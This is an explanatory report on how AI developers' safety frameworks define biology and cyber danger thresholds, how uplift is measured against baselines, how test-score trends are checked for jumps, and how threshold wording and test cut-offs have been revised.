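# Danger thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks and the gradual gains seen in biology and cyber tests

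## Safety frameworks, uplift and what would count as a jump

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for matching its precautions to its models' abilities. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or by speeding up AI research itself. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without filters).

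Test scores mostly rise a little with each new model, and a threshold is a single point on that rise. Danger may jump at that point, or the developer may have had to set the threshold somewhere and chosen a sensible place. The difference matters because companies, and now some laws, attach duties to these thresholds.

### The if-then idea

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay release or further development until it does. His main example is a model that could talk a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice,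 and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

The template dates from September 2023, when METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked developers to state in advance which test results would make it unsafe to continue and how they would respond. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. Anthropic adopted its first policy that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they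 define and assess their thresholds.

Part of the appeal is that people can sign up without agreeing on when the danger will come. Someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never come can expect to do little more than some testing. But the commitments only work if everyone can tell when the "if" condition has been met, and that has proved harder than the early documents suggest. Anthropic left the higher levels of its 2023 policy undefined and admitted to "building the airplane while flying it". When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) called pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was weak evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, though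 it said its doubts weakened the case it could make to other companies and governments.

### Uplift, and the baseline it hangs on

Thresholds for misuse depend mostly on uplift, which is the improvement in what a person or group can do with a model compared with a stated baseline without it. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers split volunteers at random, give one group the model, and compare results. Karnofsky's ideal trial would have reasonably talented non-experts try to build an actual weapon. Nobody is going to run that trial, so researchers substitute harmless tasks that are hard in similar ways.

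A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose four groups of a hundred novices attempt a fiddly but harmless laboratory procedure. With no tools, 5 succeed. With the internet, 20 do. With last year's model, 40 do, and with the new model, 45. A report could accurately give the new model's uplift as 40 percentage points over no tools, 25 over the internet, or 5 over last year's model.

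Developers measure uplift against different baselines. METR's comparison shows that OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures extra harm against a world without generative AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Amazon's threshold, which requires uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. Amazon's baseline therefore changes over time, and an unchanged model provides less uplift as free models improve.

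There is a decent argument for a moving baseline. If a new model only offers what is already cheap and easy to get, releasing it adds little risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for models whose weights anyone can download. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if developers compare each release only with existing models, total risk can grow without any single release looking bad. In the invented example of the novices, suppose five models in a row each added 5 points, taking the success rate from 20% with the internet alone to 45%. Each model would pass a "no big change from the last model" check, yet more than twice as many novices would now succeed. Comparing a model with its latest rival may be the right way to decide on a single release, but measuring how much the danger has grown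 over time requires a fixed baseline.

Keeping the baseline fixed is difficult in practice. Researchers often give the control group internet access but no AI, and Anthropic has specified "2023 level online resources". But search engines now include AI in their results and much of the web is AI-written, so a control group with unrestricted internet access gets some AI help too, which would normally make the measured uplift too small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore suggests barring control groups from certain sites.

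Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things, as a comparison in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows. The think tank RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's score from one version to the next, with no human in the experiment. A claim of "significant uplift" therefore means little unless readers know who was using the model and what they would have used instead.

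### What a threshold might mark

"Threshold" can mean a jump in measured capability, where scores rise steadily until one model scores far above the trend. It can also mean a jump in expected harm, where models keep improving at the same pace but the damage expected from them rises sharply. Or it can mean a conventional line, like a 50 mph speed limit, which is set at a specific number so that police can enforce it, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51.

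Expected harm can jump even when capability improves steadily. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a risk model in which the developer estimates how long a novice would need to cause a given harm, and then how many novices would be willing to spend that long. In a made-up example, each new model cuts the time needed by three months, from fifteen to twelve to nine to six, and the number of novices willing to spend that long rises from one to two to three to thirty. The last model saves the same three months as the others but multiplies the number of willing attackers by ten. Testing the model can't show whether real attackers' patience is clustered in this way.

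Conversely, a model's score on a biology exam might jump while expected harm barely changes, because would-be attackers still can't get the materials.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a practical reason why frameworks set thresholds on capability when the underlying concern is harm. Aviation regulators can set a tolerable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long experience of how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable history, so risk estimates are shaky. The computing power used in training is easy to count but is a poor guide to what a model can do. Capability is a compromise between the two, and the Forum calls it an indirect proxy for risk. A capability threshold thus stands in for a claim about harm. A smooth curve of test scores does not refute that claim, but it does mean that whoever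 makes the claim needs other evidence for it.

### A scale on which gains are comparable

Developers can at least test for jumps in capability, but percentage points are a poor measure of their size. If one model scores 27% on a test and its successor scores 76%, the 49-point gain looks enormous. A gain from 95% to 99% looks negligible, although it cuts the failure rate from one in twenty to one in a hundred.

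Log-odds allow a fairer comparison of the two gains. If p is the share of questions a model gets right, its odds are p/(1−p), the number of right answers per wrong one, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Going from 27% to 76% raises the log-odds from −0.99 to 1.15, a gain of about 2.1. Going from 95% to 99% raises them from 2.94 to 4.60, a gain of about 1.7. The first gain is about 1.3 times the second in log-odds, compared with about twelve times in percentage points.

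Log-odds are the preferable scale because test scores tend to follow an S-curve. Scores rise slowly while a test is too hard for the model, quickly through the middle, and slowly again near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models the score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores respond to capability, and σ is the S-shaped function. Converting the score to log-odds undoes σ and leaves α(C − D), which is linear in C. If the formula holds, equal gains in capability therefore produce equal gains in log-odds on a given test, whatever the starting score.

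That holds only within one test, because α differs between tests and a gain of 1.0 on one need not match a gain of 1.0 on another. Guessing also distorts the bottom of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 27% is barely better than chance, and after correcting for guessing, the rise from 27% to 76% is about 4.4 in log-odds, twice the uncorrected figure. At the top, a few faulty questions can make 100% unreachable, and on a hundred-question test, 95% and 99% are only four answers apart. A test at that stage is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between good models. Log-odds magnify differences near the top of the scale, including those due to noise.

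### The test for a jump

To test for a jump, an evaluator plots the scores of at least three earlier models on a suitable scale, extends the trend to the new model, and checks whether the new model's score lies clearly above it. Two earlier models are too few, because a line fits any two points perfectly and so can't show how much scores normally vary. The evaluator then repeats the test on at least one other scale.

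Suppose three models released six months apart score 27%, 40% and 55%. In log-odds that is −1.0, −0.4 and 0.2, a rise of 0.6 each time. The next model should reach 0.8, or 69%. It actually scores 76%, which is 1.15. It beats the trend by 0.35, or about three and a half months of progress, and 42 of the 49 points between the first model and the fourth were simply the trend. (In percentage points the same trend line would predict a score of 111% three releases later.)

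Judging whether a model is clearly above trend requires an error range. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index. It placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some observers had seen little difference between the two models, partly because several of the tests they used were close to saturated.

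The second scale is there in case a model happens to suit one set of questions. Different scales do sometimes disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up on four scales and found strong evidence of one on three, all of which leaned towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, built from coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. On the other three, the best fit used separate lines for older models and for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

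A single new model above the old trend could reflect either a one-time jump or a faster rate of progress, and telling the two apart requires results from its successors. Tests for a change of slope are also prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated data containing no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. Anthropic applied a similar method to Mythos Preview and found that its own rate of progress had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. Such a result justifies further investigation but can't settle much alone.

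Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on which earlier models it is compared with. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A model that scores 14 points more than the best model of a year earlier is on the trend for reasoning models, but 16 months ahead of the trend for models without reasoning.

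### Dates, compute and generations

The horizontal axis does not have to be time, although all of this assumes it is. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. These two points can fall at different times.

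Ho and colleagues found that ten times the training compute, with methods unchanged, added an average of about 0.39 to their capability measure across three families of Meta's Llama models. The best models overall were gaining about 0.55 a year. A developer that suddenly used ten times as much training compute would therefore produce a model about eight months ahead of the trend by release date (six to ten, depending on the Llama family), but exactly on the trend by compute. This would be a jump for people who have to patch hospitals' software before attackers get hold of the model, because they would have less time to do it. It would not be a sign that AI had started to improve in a new way, because the extra compute would explain the gain.

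Measuring progress by model generation is the most natural choice but probably the least reliable, since a generation is whatever a company decides to give a new name. If two developers improve at the same speed, one that releases a model every year will show four times the gain per generation of one that releases a model every quarter. Using dates does not entirely solve this, because frequent releases put more points on the chart and can make progress look faster than it is. To address the problem, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways and checked that its conclusions held in all of them. One version counted only the major numbered releases, and another filled in the days between record-setting models.

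## How the danger thresholds are worded and how the wording has moved

Developers define each danger threshold in a sentence or two of ordinary English, and they have rewritten those sentences several times. They need these definitions because a trend line can show how fast models are improving but not how good a model has to be before it is dangerous.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but in August 2026 Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also in its second version, starts from the catastrophes the company wants to prevent and works back to what a model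 would have to do to cause them.

The table below uses some new terms. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) is a lower tier that Google DeepMind added in April 2026. RAND's security levels rank protections for model weights by how capable a thief they could stop. Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's variant, meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a package of safeguards: filters on dangerous requests, vetting of trusted users, constant testing for ways around the filters, and tighter security. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A hardened system is one set up to resist attack, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

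| Threshold | Actor helped | Kind of harm | Baseline | Safeguard triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, biology CCL | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind, biology TCL | People with low to medium resources | Material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Risk assessment before outside release; "adequate" security |
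| Google DeepMind, cyber CCL | Unspecified | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" from high-impact attacks | No generative AI | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Unspecified | ASL-3 protections |
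| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | New weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | ASL-3 protections, covering more topics |
| OpenAI, High biology | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Misuse safeguards before outside release; stronger security |
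| OpenAI, Critical biology | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat, or production of a regulated or novel one without human help | Unspecified | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, High cyber | Unspecified | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of relevant flaws | "Existing bottlenecks" | As for High biology, plus safeguards for large-scale internal use |
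| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Nobody; the model works alone | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | Unspecified | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Meta, High, biology | Low- and moderate-skill actors for known weapons; high-skill actors for known or novel ones | Spread of medium- or high-impact weapons | No general-purpose AI | Release only once mitigations bring risk down to "moderate or lower" |
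| Meta, High, cyber | Unspecified | Mass casualties or significant financial loss from intrusions, zero-days or scams | No frontier AI | Release only once mitigations bring risk down to "moderate or lower" |

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, while Google DeepMind has one, OpenAI has two and Meta lists three cyber outcomes. The companies agree more on biology, where all four have a threshold for people with modest skills or resources.

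Not everything in the last column is a firm commitment. Google DeepMind only recommends its security levels, and may adopt lower ones if other developers' comparable models are less well protected. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers have security of roughly RAND level 4, enough to thwart even well-staffed attackers. Anthropic itself, however, plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more topics and advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats.

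### Words that admit degrees

Nearly every threshold depends on a word for how much help is too much. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns models that "significantly help" their users, OpenAI's High biology threshold concerns "meaningful" assistance, and Meta's High level applies to models that could "substantially contribute" to an attack. None of the companies defines these words with a number. If 20 in 100 novices succeeded in a trial using the tools of 2021 and 27 in 100 succeeded using the model, the wording would not settle whether to treat the difference as seven more people in a hundred, which may not seem very meaningful, or as about a third more successful attackers, which may seem very meaningful.

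Google DeepMind's biology CCL has a different problem, because it has no such word. It covers any uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its size. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A model that raises the chance to 1.1 in 1,000 adds one expected death a year, and a model that raises it to 10 in 1,000 adds ninety. Both fit the wording, but presumably nobody at Google DeepMind means to count the first, so the wording must leave out some minimum amount. The cyber CCL adds the word "sufficient", but it means sufficient to cause additional expected harm, so the minimum is still unstated.

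Companies do better at defining the size of the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as the benchmark for novel weapons, but for non-novel ones it refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Elsewhere in the policy it gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk, and these are much worse than thousands of deaths. So Anthropic's threshold for people with a science degree and OpenAI's threshold for novices, which look alike in the table, may concern attacks of quite different sizes. Google DeepMind gives no figures for either "severe" or "significant", although only those two words distinguish its CCL from its TCL.

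(The legal definitions are somewhere else again. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that adapts parts of its own policy to the laws of California and the European Union.)

In cyber, the words open to interpretation mostly describe the target. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" flaws, and its Critical threshold to "many" hardened critical systems. If a model broke into three of forty well-defended systems, it would be unclear whether three counts as "many". The Critical threshold also requires working exploits "of all severity levels". Read strictly, this would exclude a model that is superb at finding serious flaws but useless at finding minor ones, which can't be the intention.

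Meta comes closest to specifying a measurable quantity. One of its cyber scenarios concerns flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. An evaluator could at least estimate a month of expert work. But the model must also find and exploit the flaws for "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without frontier AI, and Meta gives no figure for "significantly less".

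### Google DeepMind's minimal set

A vaguely worded threshold isn't necessarily arbitrary, since it may be a poor description of a real boundary. That would be true of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) if they are set the way the company describes. It says its staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the CCL as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to lead to harm by those paths. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, uses the same formula.

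Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a certain type of attacker can do three of them unaided. The model has to supply the other two, and those two abilities together are the minimal set. If the model supplies only one, the attack fails just as surely as if it had supplied neither.

This is a factual claim that could turn out to be false, unlike a line set by convention, such as a speed limit. If Google DeepMind has found the minimal set, a slightly lower threshold would catch models that can't complete the path, and a slightly higher one would miss models that can. The company relies on this in its release rules. It accepts the risk of a model that has reached no threshold because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to dangerous scenarios. That inference holds only if the capabilities the model lacks are necessary ones. If the threshold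 were only a convention, a model just below it would contribute almost as much as a model just above it.

There are good reasons to doubt that biology or hacking divides so neatly. An attacker who has worked in a laboratory may need help with one step, and one who hasn't may need help with four, so "low to medium resourced actors" covers many minimal sets of abilities instead of one. Abilities also improve by degrees. A model can go from helping a novice diagnose a failed experiment a third of the time to half and then most of the time, and harm gets steadily easier without there being a score at which it first becomes possible. The derivation also covers only the main foreseeable paths to harm, so a model that falls short on all of them could still help with one that nobody thought of.

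A more basic difficulty is that the published CCLs do not name any capabilities. Once worked out, the minimal set could be written as a list of things the model must be able to do, but the biology CCL instead describes a result, uplift in reference scenarios leading to severe harm. The framework does not set out those scenarios. There may be sound security reasons for this, since a list of the steps attackers find hardest would help them, but outsiders have to take the minimal set on trust.

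Meta publishes something closer to such a list. For low- and moderate-skill attackers who want known weapons, its example capabilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarize technical material for non-experts. Meta withholds the full steps, calls these capabilities examples, not a minimum, and warns that the route to a catastrophe involves many elements besides the model. Readers can still compare current models with the list and see that several would have most of these capabilities. They can't make the same comparison with Google DeepMind's wording.

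### Changes in kind and changes in amount

Of the developers, OpenAI most clearly claims that its thresholds separate different kinds of danger. It reserves High for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for those that create a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. The biology thresholds follow this distinction closely. High covers a model that enables novices to make existing threats, while Critical covers one that enables experts to make a new threat about as dangerous as the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control's top risk category, or that can carry out the whole production cycle with no human involved.

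Anthropic draws a similar line between non-novel and novel weapons. Unusually, its upper threshold requires the model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise rather than just speed people up, so that a well-resourced team could design, test and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Footnotes define several of the vaguer terms. "Well-resourced" means something like a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international departments, and "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These footnotes make it the most precise of the biology thresholds, though some of them use "e.g.", which leaves some room for interpretation.

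To apply a threshold of this type, evaluators answer a yes-or-no question about whether the team needed the specialist. But Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" and Meta's "significantly less cost" are amounts, so someone has to decide how much is enough to meet the threshold.

A change in kind for one person is usually a gradual change across a population. A particular novice either produces the agent or doesn't, but among a thousand novices with a given model, some share will succeed, and that share can rise slowly from one model to the next. "Enables novices to create known threats" therefore needs a number for that share, though it reads as if it doesn't. Thresholds about teams and specialists have the same problem, because a model might replace the specialist on an easy design problem long before it can on a hard one.

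Adding intermediate cases also makes the gap between kinds of threat look smaller. OpenAI's biology thresholds go straight from novices with known agents to experts with novel ones. Meta includes cases in between, such as skilled groups that scale up production of a known high-impact agent, or that upgrade a weaker agent until it matches a stronger one. Each case seems a modest step from the next. The danger may jump at one of them, but the wording doesn't single one out.

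In cyber, it is hard to find a difference of kind between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. High already includes the automation of end-to-end operations, so a model can reach it without a human operator. At Critical, the targets are "hardened" instead of "reasonably hardened", there are many of them, and the attack strategies are novel. The novel strategies could reasonably count as a new kind of threat, but the targets are only more numerous and harder to attack. The phrase "without human intervention" appears only at Critical and seems to mark the move from guided to unguided attacks, but it's unclear what a human would still do in the automated end-to-end operations at High.

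In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI repeated the Critical definition almost word for word and said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model met it. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then explained the threshold to the public by saying that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is a looser condition than the framework's, which is working without human intervention. If a person stepped in twice during a long attack, the attack would meet the public description but arguably not the framework's. A plain-language summary isn't a revision, and there's no sign that OpenAI judged Astra by the looser version, but the two descriptions differ on how much human help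 the model may have.

Meta's two upper levels depend partly on how a model will be released. A model is High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. It is Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and nothing can mitigate the risk in the planned setting. The same model might therefore be High under one release plan and Critical under another. The second route to Critical is also hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that its thresholds describe risk before mitigation, because it requires a judgment about whether mitigation would work.

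### The revisions and the reasons given

In April 2025 OpenAI cut its levels from four to two, dropping "low" and "medium" because, according to its changelog, they played no operational part in its work. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the remaining two "map to specific operational commitments". High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too. This is a sensible reason for a company to have two levels, but it concerns procedures rather than biology or computer security. The changelog lists the distinction between existing and new threats among the same set of changes, which suggests that OpenAI had named the levels High and Critical before it used that distinction to justify them.

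Anthropic has revised its upper biology threshold more than once. In March 2025, according to Anthropic's record of updates, it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. By February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, the threshold was no longer limited to states. It covered significant help to actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and only for weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold to focus on scarce expertise, and version 3.4 keeps that wording.

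The May revision made the threshold easier to meet in one way and harder in another. The harm now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, so a model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon of about that severity would meet the new wording but not the old. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing anyone, and whose help could lead to something far worse than COVID-19, would meet the old wording but perhaps not the new. In the changelog, Anthropic explains only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". It doesn't say what was wrong with the February version or whether any test result prompted the change.

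Anthropic is more open about other changes in its changelog. In October 2024 the company downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint, explaining that it had originally been an attempt to have "some threshold" while its understanding of the threats improved. Anthropic was plainly describing a line drawn by convention, though the line concerned autonomy, not weapons. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests for each level of safeguards before reaching the previous one, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic was objecting to the idea that dangerous biology, dangerous autonomy and so on would all arrive together, so that one level could cover them. Each could still have a sharp boundary of its own, so the statement doesn't imply that there are no real boundaries.

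Google DeepMind gives fewer reasons for its revisions, and its changelog mostly lists what changed. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the September 2025 version had "sharpened" the CCL definitions to pick out the threats that deserved the strictest governance. According to an April 2026 update to that post, the new Tracked Capability Levels would help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

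A TCL is a capability threshold at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of significant, but not severe, harm. The biology TCL uses the same actors and reference scenarios as the CCL, but it refers to a material risk of attacks that could cause significant harm instead of "additional expected harm at severe scale". The duties are also lighter. Google DeepMind will assess the remaining risk before it releases such a model outside the company, but it doesn't require a safety case or recommend a particular security level. There is no TCL for cyber, although smaller cyberattacks are far more common than smaller biological ones. The company may add TCLs for other risks as it learns more about the threats.

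A lower tier doesn't contradict the minimal-set idea, because a smaller attack is a different outcome and may need fewer capabilities. But harm varies continuously in size, so someone still had to decide where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, and analyzing attack paths can't determine that line.

OpenAI removed its lower levels, which triggered no duties, a year before Google DeepMind added a lower level that does. The two companies probably don't disagree about how danger is distributed. Both seem to have kept as many levels as they had procedures for, which would be reasonable whether or not the danger rises in steps.

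### Whether revision counts against a real boundary

A company might revise its danger thresholds because it has learned more about how attacks fail, so a revision alone doesn't show whether the thresholds track a real danger. The reasons for the changes, and whether the wording is becoming more stable, are better evidence.

The companies' stated reasons give little evidence that anyone has located a boundary where danger begins. OpenAI had an operational reason for using two levels. The reasons Anthropic gave for its May revision and Google DeepMind gave for sharpening its CCLs are compatible with new evidence about where danger begins, but neither company cites any. If the thresholds do mark jumps, the jumps are more likely to be in harm than in capability. In October 2024 Anthropic observed that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and none of the three companies defends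 its biology or cyber thresholds by citing a sudden leap in capability.

Agreement between developers would be better evidence, if they had reached it independently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all distinguish attackers who use known agents from attackers who develop novel ones. That distinction may well reflect a real difference, since defenders can prepare for an agent they know about. But the companies read each other's frameworks, so shared wording may show only that they borrowed it. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly shaped its own criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, and that its capability reports parallel Anthropic's. In cyber, where developers have had as much opportunity to borrow, Anthropic's policy still has no threshold and the other three have quite different ones.

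Outsiders are suspicious of the timing, with some reason. Anthropic rewrote its policy after its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, and Constantin's report of a rewrite at OpenAI came eleven days after the company's first announcement about Astra. But people also learn most about a threshold when they get close to it, and OpenAI had already written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was honestly correcting a threshold or moving it to avoid crossing it.

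A developer could help show whether a revision clarified a threshold or changed it by judging the same model under the old and new wording and publishing both verdicts. If the verdicts agreed, the revision was mostly a clarification. If they differed, readers would at least know which models the change had let through or caught. Without this comparison, a company could truthfully say in 2025 and again in late 2026 that its models were below the upper biology threshold, even if the danger had changed. Anthropic's earlier statement would have been about state programs, and its later one about a team that can't find a specialist to hire.

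## How a worded threshold becomes a test score

Nobody can test a model directly for "meaningful" assistance, so developers choose tasks they can mark and pick a score on each that will count as a warning. This score is called an indicative threshold. A model that reaches it may also have reached the worded threshold, and someone then has to decide whether it has.

### From a threat scenario to a cut-off

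Most developers follow roughly the process described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. They work with outside experts to identify how an attack might unfold and where the bottlenecks are, meaning the steps where most attackers would fail. They then find a test of the skill needed to get past a bottleneck and choose a cut-off score, allowing some margin for error. People make the final judgment after weighing all the results together.

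OpenAI turned its High biology threshold into test scores in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 report on the model's tests. The scenario is a novice making a known agent. OpenAI hypothesizes that a main bottleneck is laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed, so it gives its models four sets of troubleshooting questions. On three sets, the cut-off is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (31%, 54% and 36.4%). On the fourth it is 80%, the score experts reach when their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer. Astra beat three of the four cut-offs, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High.

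Developers may be testing for the wrong bottleneck. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial in which all participants did surprisingly well, including those without a model. The trial had only eight participants and basic tasks, but it suggests that a lack of hands-on skill may stop fewer novices than experts think. If so, a model could fail the troubleshooting questions and still give an attacker the help that matters. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can combine models, using one for ideas and another for details, while developers usually test each model alone.

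Developers also have a good deal of choice in setting the cut-offs. OpenAI based its 31% figure on a trial in which 36 virologists answered the questions, rounding up the 78th-percentile expert's score of 30.8%. Anthropic used the same test and the same experts for Claude Opus 4, but took their average, 22.1%. A model that scored 25% would have reached Anthropic's cut-off but not OpenAI's. The 36.4% figure comes from a trial with only twelve experts, so it depends on the score of about the third- or fourth-best expert.

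The Frontier Model Forum calls expert performance a "natural threshold for ruling out risk". It says this assumes that novices who perform well below expert level, even with a model's help, don't pose an unacceptable risk. That assumption is plausible for many laboratory tasks, but it is only a reason to worry less about low scores. It doesn't imply that danger rises steeply once a model matches an expert, or that the 80th percentile is a better threshold than the 60th.

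### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Because a model can improve a lot between full assessments, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its CCLs to flag that a model might reach a CCL before the next assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. An alert threshold can draw on expert opinion and other information as well as test scores.

The faster models improve, the bigger the buffer needs to be. Suppose a CCL corresponded to 70% on some test and models gained at most 8 points between assessments. An alert at 60% would then give enough warning. If the gain doubled to 16 points, a model could score 59% at one assessment and 75% at the next, passing the CCL without first setting off the alert. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

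When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed. If it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still "distant from a CCL", it may update the alert threshold as part of its response.

There's a sensible case for this rule, because whoever set the first alert was guessing, and an alarm that goes off for every new model soon stops being informative. But the company needs an alert because it can't easily measure how far a model is from the CCL, and the rule lets it overrule the alert based on an opinion about that same distance. If Google DeepMind moved an alert from 60% to 68%, it might be correcting a bad guess or using up its buffer. Outsiders could tell which only if the company published the change and the evidence for it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level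 of subjective analysis".

### OpenAI's signs of Critical biology

OpenAI thinks the bottlenecks to reaching its Critical biology threshold include having creative ideas and designing pathogens. Its four current tests cover design, using harmless or contained experiments as stand-ins. In each, the model predicts experimental results, and three of the four use unpublished data so the model can't have memorized the answers.

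| Test | How OpenAI scores it | Cut-off | GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging prediction | Agreement between predicted and measured rankings | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Protein-function prediction | Share of the variation in results explained | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Cell-entry prediction | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Virus–host co-evolution | Likelihood score (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 13.13 |

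Astra fell short on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. It did no better than Sol on two of them, although it had improved enough in cyber for OpenAI to declare it Critical there.

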